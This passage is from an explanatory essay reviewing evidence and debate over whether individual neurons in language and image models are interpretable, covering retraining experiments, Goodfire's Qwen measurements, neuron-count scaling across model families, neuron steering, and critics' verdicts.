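The essay's best evidence against superposition comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements developed since, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained the new network at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should have mixed more unrelated things together. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds.

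This experiment is persuasive because the two explanations predict different results. But it was done on an image network, and "easy to interpret" is a judgement rather than a measurement.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures in language models as "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

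But someone else could reasonably count three jobs. Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations are included. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When Cammarata looked more closely at only the strong activations, about 97 per cent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the overall score is only a rough guide, kept because early reviewers wanted a number.

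Anyone who looks hard enough can find a common theme in most lists of examples after the fact, so the V-shape account should also be tested on its predictions. If it is correct, the neuron should activate for a V painted on a wall but not for a car photographed from the side.

### Four measurements in a second model

In November, Goodfire published a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of this model divides most of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Because the study used a different model, it does not directly test the 90 per cent figure.

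Tigges and colleagues looked for three ways neurons could be the wrong thing to study. Neurons might have no identifiable role. They might activate strongly on inputs too varied for a short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when and how strongly a neuron will activate.

To find a neuron's role, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove it on different occasions and how its output affected later ones. They grouped similar occasions into "modes". More than half of the neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it.

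| What the researchers did | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero | Loss rose by 2.9% | Whether strong activations are enough for most of the model's predictions |
| Had a judge model use a description to predict whether a neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text | Whether the description separates the neuron's inputs from unrelated ones |
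| Replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description | Recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablation | Whether the description can stand in for the neuron |
| Wrote text to fit a description | Activations above any in 10 billion tokens of text | Whether the description names something that drives the neuron |

The first result shows which activations researchers can ignore, and it requires no description of any neuron. It doesn't mean that 92 per cent of the neurons are useless, because different neurons are strongly active on different tokens.

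The 2.9 per cent rise in loss is an average, so it could include serious failures on some tokens. If the loss started at 2, it rose by 0.058. That could be a small increase on every token, or an increase of 5.8 on one token in a hundred and none on the rest.

The 95 per cent score does measure prediction, but random text is an easy comparison. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado and, in rare cases, to tornadoes. Random passages would hardly ever expose a description that left out the tornadoes. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about Utah. If a neuron rarely fires, most predictions that it will fire can be wrong even at 95 per cent accuracy, as the earlier base-rate example showed.

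The simulation result is more informative. The score is

share recovered = (damage undone by the simulated activations) / (most damage that could be undone)

Suppose that ablating a neuron does 10 units of damage to the model's predictions, and that at most 8 of these can be undone. If the simulated activations undo 5.84 units, the score is 73 per cent, although 4.16 units of damage remain. Unlike a correlation, this measure gives more weight to errors that affect the model's predictions more, so a description can't score well just by matching large activations that have no effect.

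The simulation covers only strong activations, here roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent. Tigges and colleagues found that these account for most of a neuron's effect and are the easiest to describe. The simulation would miss anything the model does through many weak activations acting together. The score also concerns the damage from ablating one neuron. Leo Gao's strictest tests replace all of a model's activations at once, and no method has yet scored above zero on them.

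Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but they claim that a neuron's important activations have a few functions, which a short description can capture. The four results support this claim better than they support the essay's title.

### Counting the neurons behind one prediction

Even if every neuron were readable, the number a model uses at once would matter. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, researchers posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the first of Goodfire's tests on 23 open models. They allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

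Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. The largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times as high. The same pattern held in the other three families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token.

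| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Nobody could read 286,000 neuron descriptions to explain one word, but explaining a particular behaviour may take far fewer, since most of the active neurons could be irrelevant to it. inneratom-ai credits earlier work by the research group Transluce with showing that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful.

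Goodfire's own figure also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent, but they also left intact a shared expert that runs on every token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the share of active neurons kept rose to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12 per cent. The correction weakens Goodfire's result but doesn't overturn it, because 12 per cent is still a minority.

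The router may explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. If a router sent an expert only place names, a neuron in that expert could look highly selective for places even though the router had done the selecting. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

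### Making a neuron fire and changing what a model does

Writing text that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in the 10 billion tokens is an impressive test of a description, because the description has to work outside familiar data. Bashivan and colleagues did something similar when they designed images to drive sites in a macaque's brain.

Both experiments control a neuron through its inputs, but a control test of the model requires producing a chosen change in the model's behaviour. Someone could make the Colorado neuron fire as strongly as they liked without knowing how to stop the model from making mistakes about Colorado. The text that activates a neuron also activates many others, so a change in the model's answer would not show what that neuron contributed.

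Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, came closer to testing control in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They treated each neuron as a ready-made steering vector, since a neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, using example passages, automatic descriptions and a readout of each neuron's effect. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and needed no labelled examples.

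This is better evidence of understanding than most successful steering, because the researchers chose each neuron using an account of what it does. The detection results were weaker. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

A neuron's output matters because a description of only the inputs that activate it can be misleading. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, which is traditionally attributed to John. The neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, but an automatic description of what activates it did not mention the name.

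This neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output serves one function. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's general picture, although it answers a narrower question, because a neuron could promote one concept on one input and an unrelated concept on another without ever contributing both at once.

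### How neurons combine

A perfect description of every neuron would still leave out how the neurons work together. For example, two networks given the earlier puzzle with two shapes and two faces could each have one neuron that detects whether the shapes match and another that detects whether the faces match. The first network answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and the second answers "yes" only if both match. Descriptions of when these two neurons activate would be identical in both networks, but the networks would give different answers whenever neither pair matches.

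Tigges and colleagues partly avoid this problem by tracing where a neuron's input comes from and where its output goes, which shows the local connections of one neuron at a time. Explaining a longer computation requires combining many of these pieces, and small errors can build up. If an answer depended on 20 neurons, and each neuron's description were right on 95 per cent of inputs, with independent errors, all 20 descriptions would be right on only about 36 per cent of inputs (0.95²⁰). Some errors would not affect the answer, but others might, and the scores for single neurons don't distinguish the two.

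Facts in language models are spread out in this way. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Encouragingly, those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This means the individual neurons can be interpreted, but someone still has to work out how they combine.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees with Cammarata that neurons probably don't use superposition to represent extra features, partly because doing so everywhere would create too much interference. But Linsefors does expect something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. A model's neurons could therefore be easier to interpret than the residual stream through which they communicate.

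Cammarata concedes part of this. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken the claims too far, that the good news was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

### Why the verdicts differ

The best-known criticisms also come from the MIT Technology Review article, which appeared three weeks before the companion study. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top-tier models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. There is no agreed way to count a model's "inner workings", so the percentage is best taken to mean "almost nothing".

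Hilton's figure concerns a whole model and Cammarata's 90 per cent concerns poles, so both can be roughly right. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use an account of a model to estimate how often the model fails catastrophically, and would then train the model to lower that estimate. Neuron descriptions don't provide that estimate. ARC could describe five neurons in a network of 432 parameters but still had no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

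Chris Potts of Stanford regarded the essay as mostly a hunch and said it left the underlying problems as hard as before. The first criticism was fair in October, when the evidence was an informal essay with preliminary audits, but it is less fair now that Tigges and colleagues have published measurements. The second still applies for anyone who thinks the underlying problem is how neurons combine.

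Neel Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. Shone and Dunlap's results for steering and detection are useful but modest by the practical standard that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already adopted. Their finding that neurons can also help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in a model may matter more, particularly when nobody has labelled examples of the behaviour.

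In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire studies but asks what the descriptions would reveal about behaviour that nobody has seen, since one of the field's original aims was to anticipate problematic behaviour before it appears in use. Text that makes one neuron fire at record levels is unusual only in that respect, so a good score on it gives little assurance about a model in an unfamiliar situation, where many neurons may be active in new combinations.

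inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 per cent claim next with a labelling study. If the study confirms the figure, it will strengthen Cammarata's description of individual neurons. It would give Hilton no estimate of a model's behaviour and Nanda no better tool, so both could accept the result and keep their verdicts.
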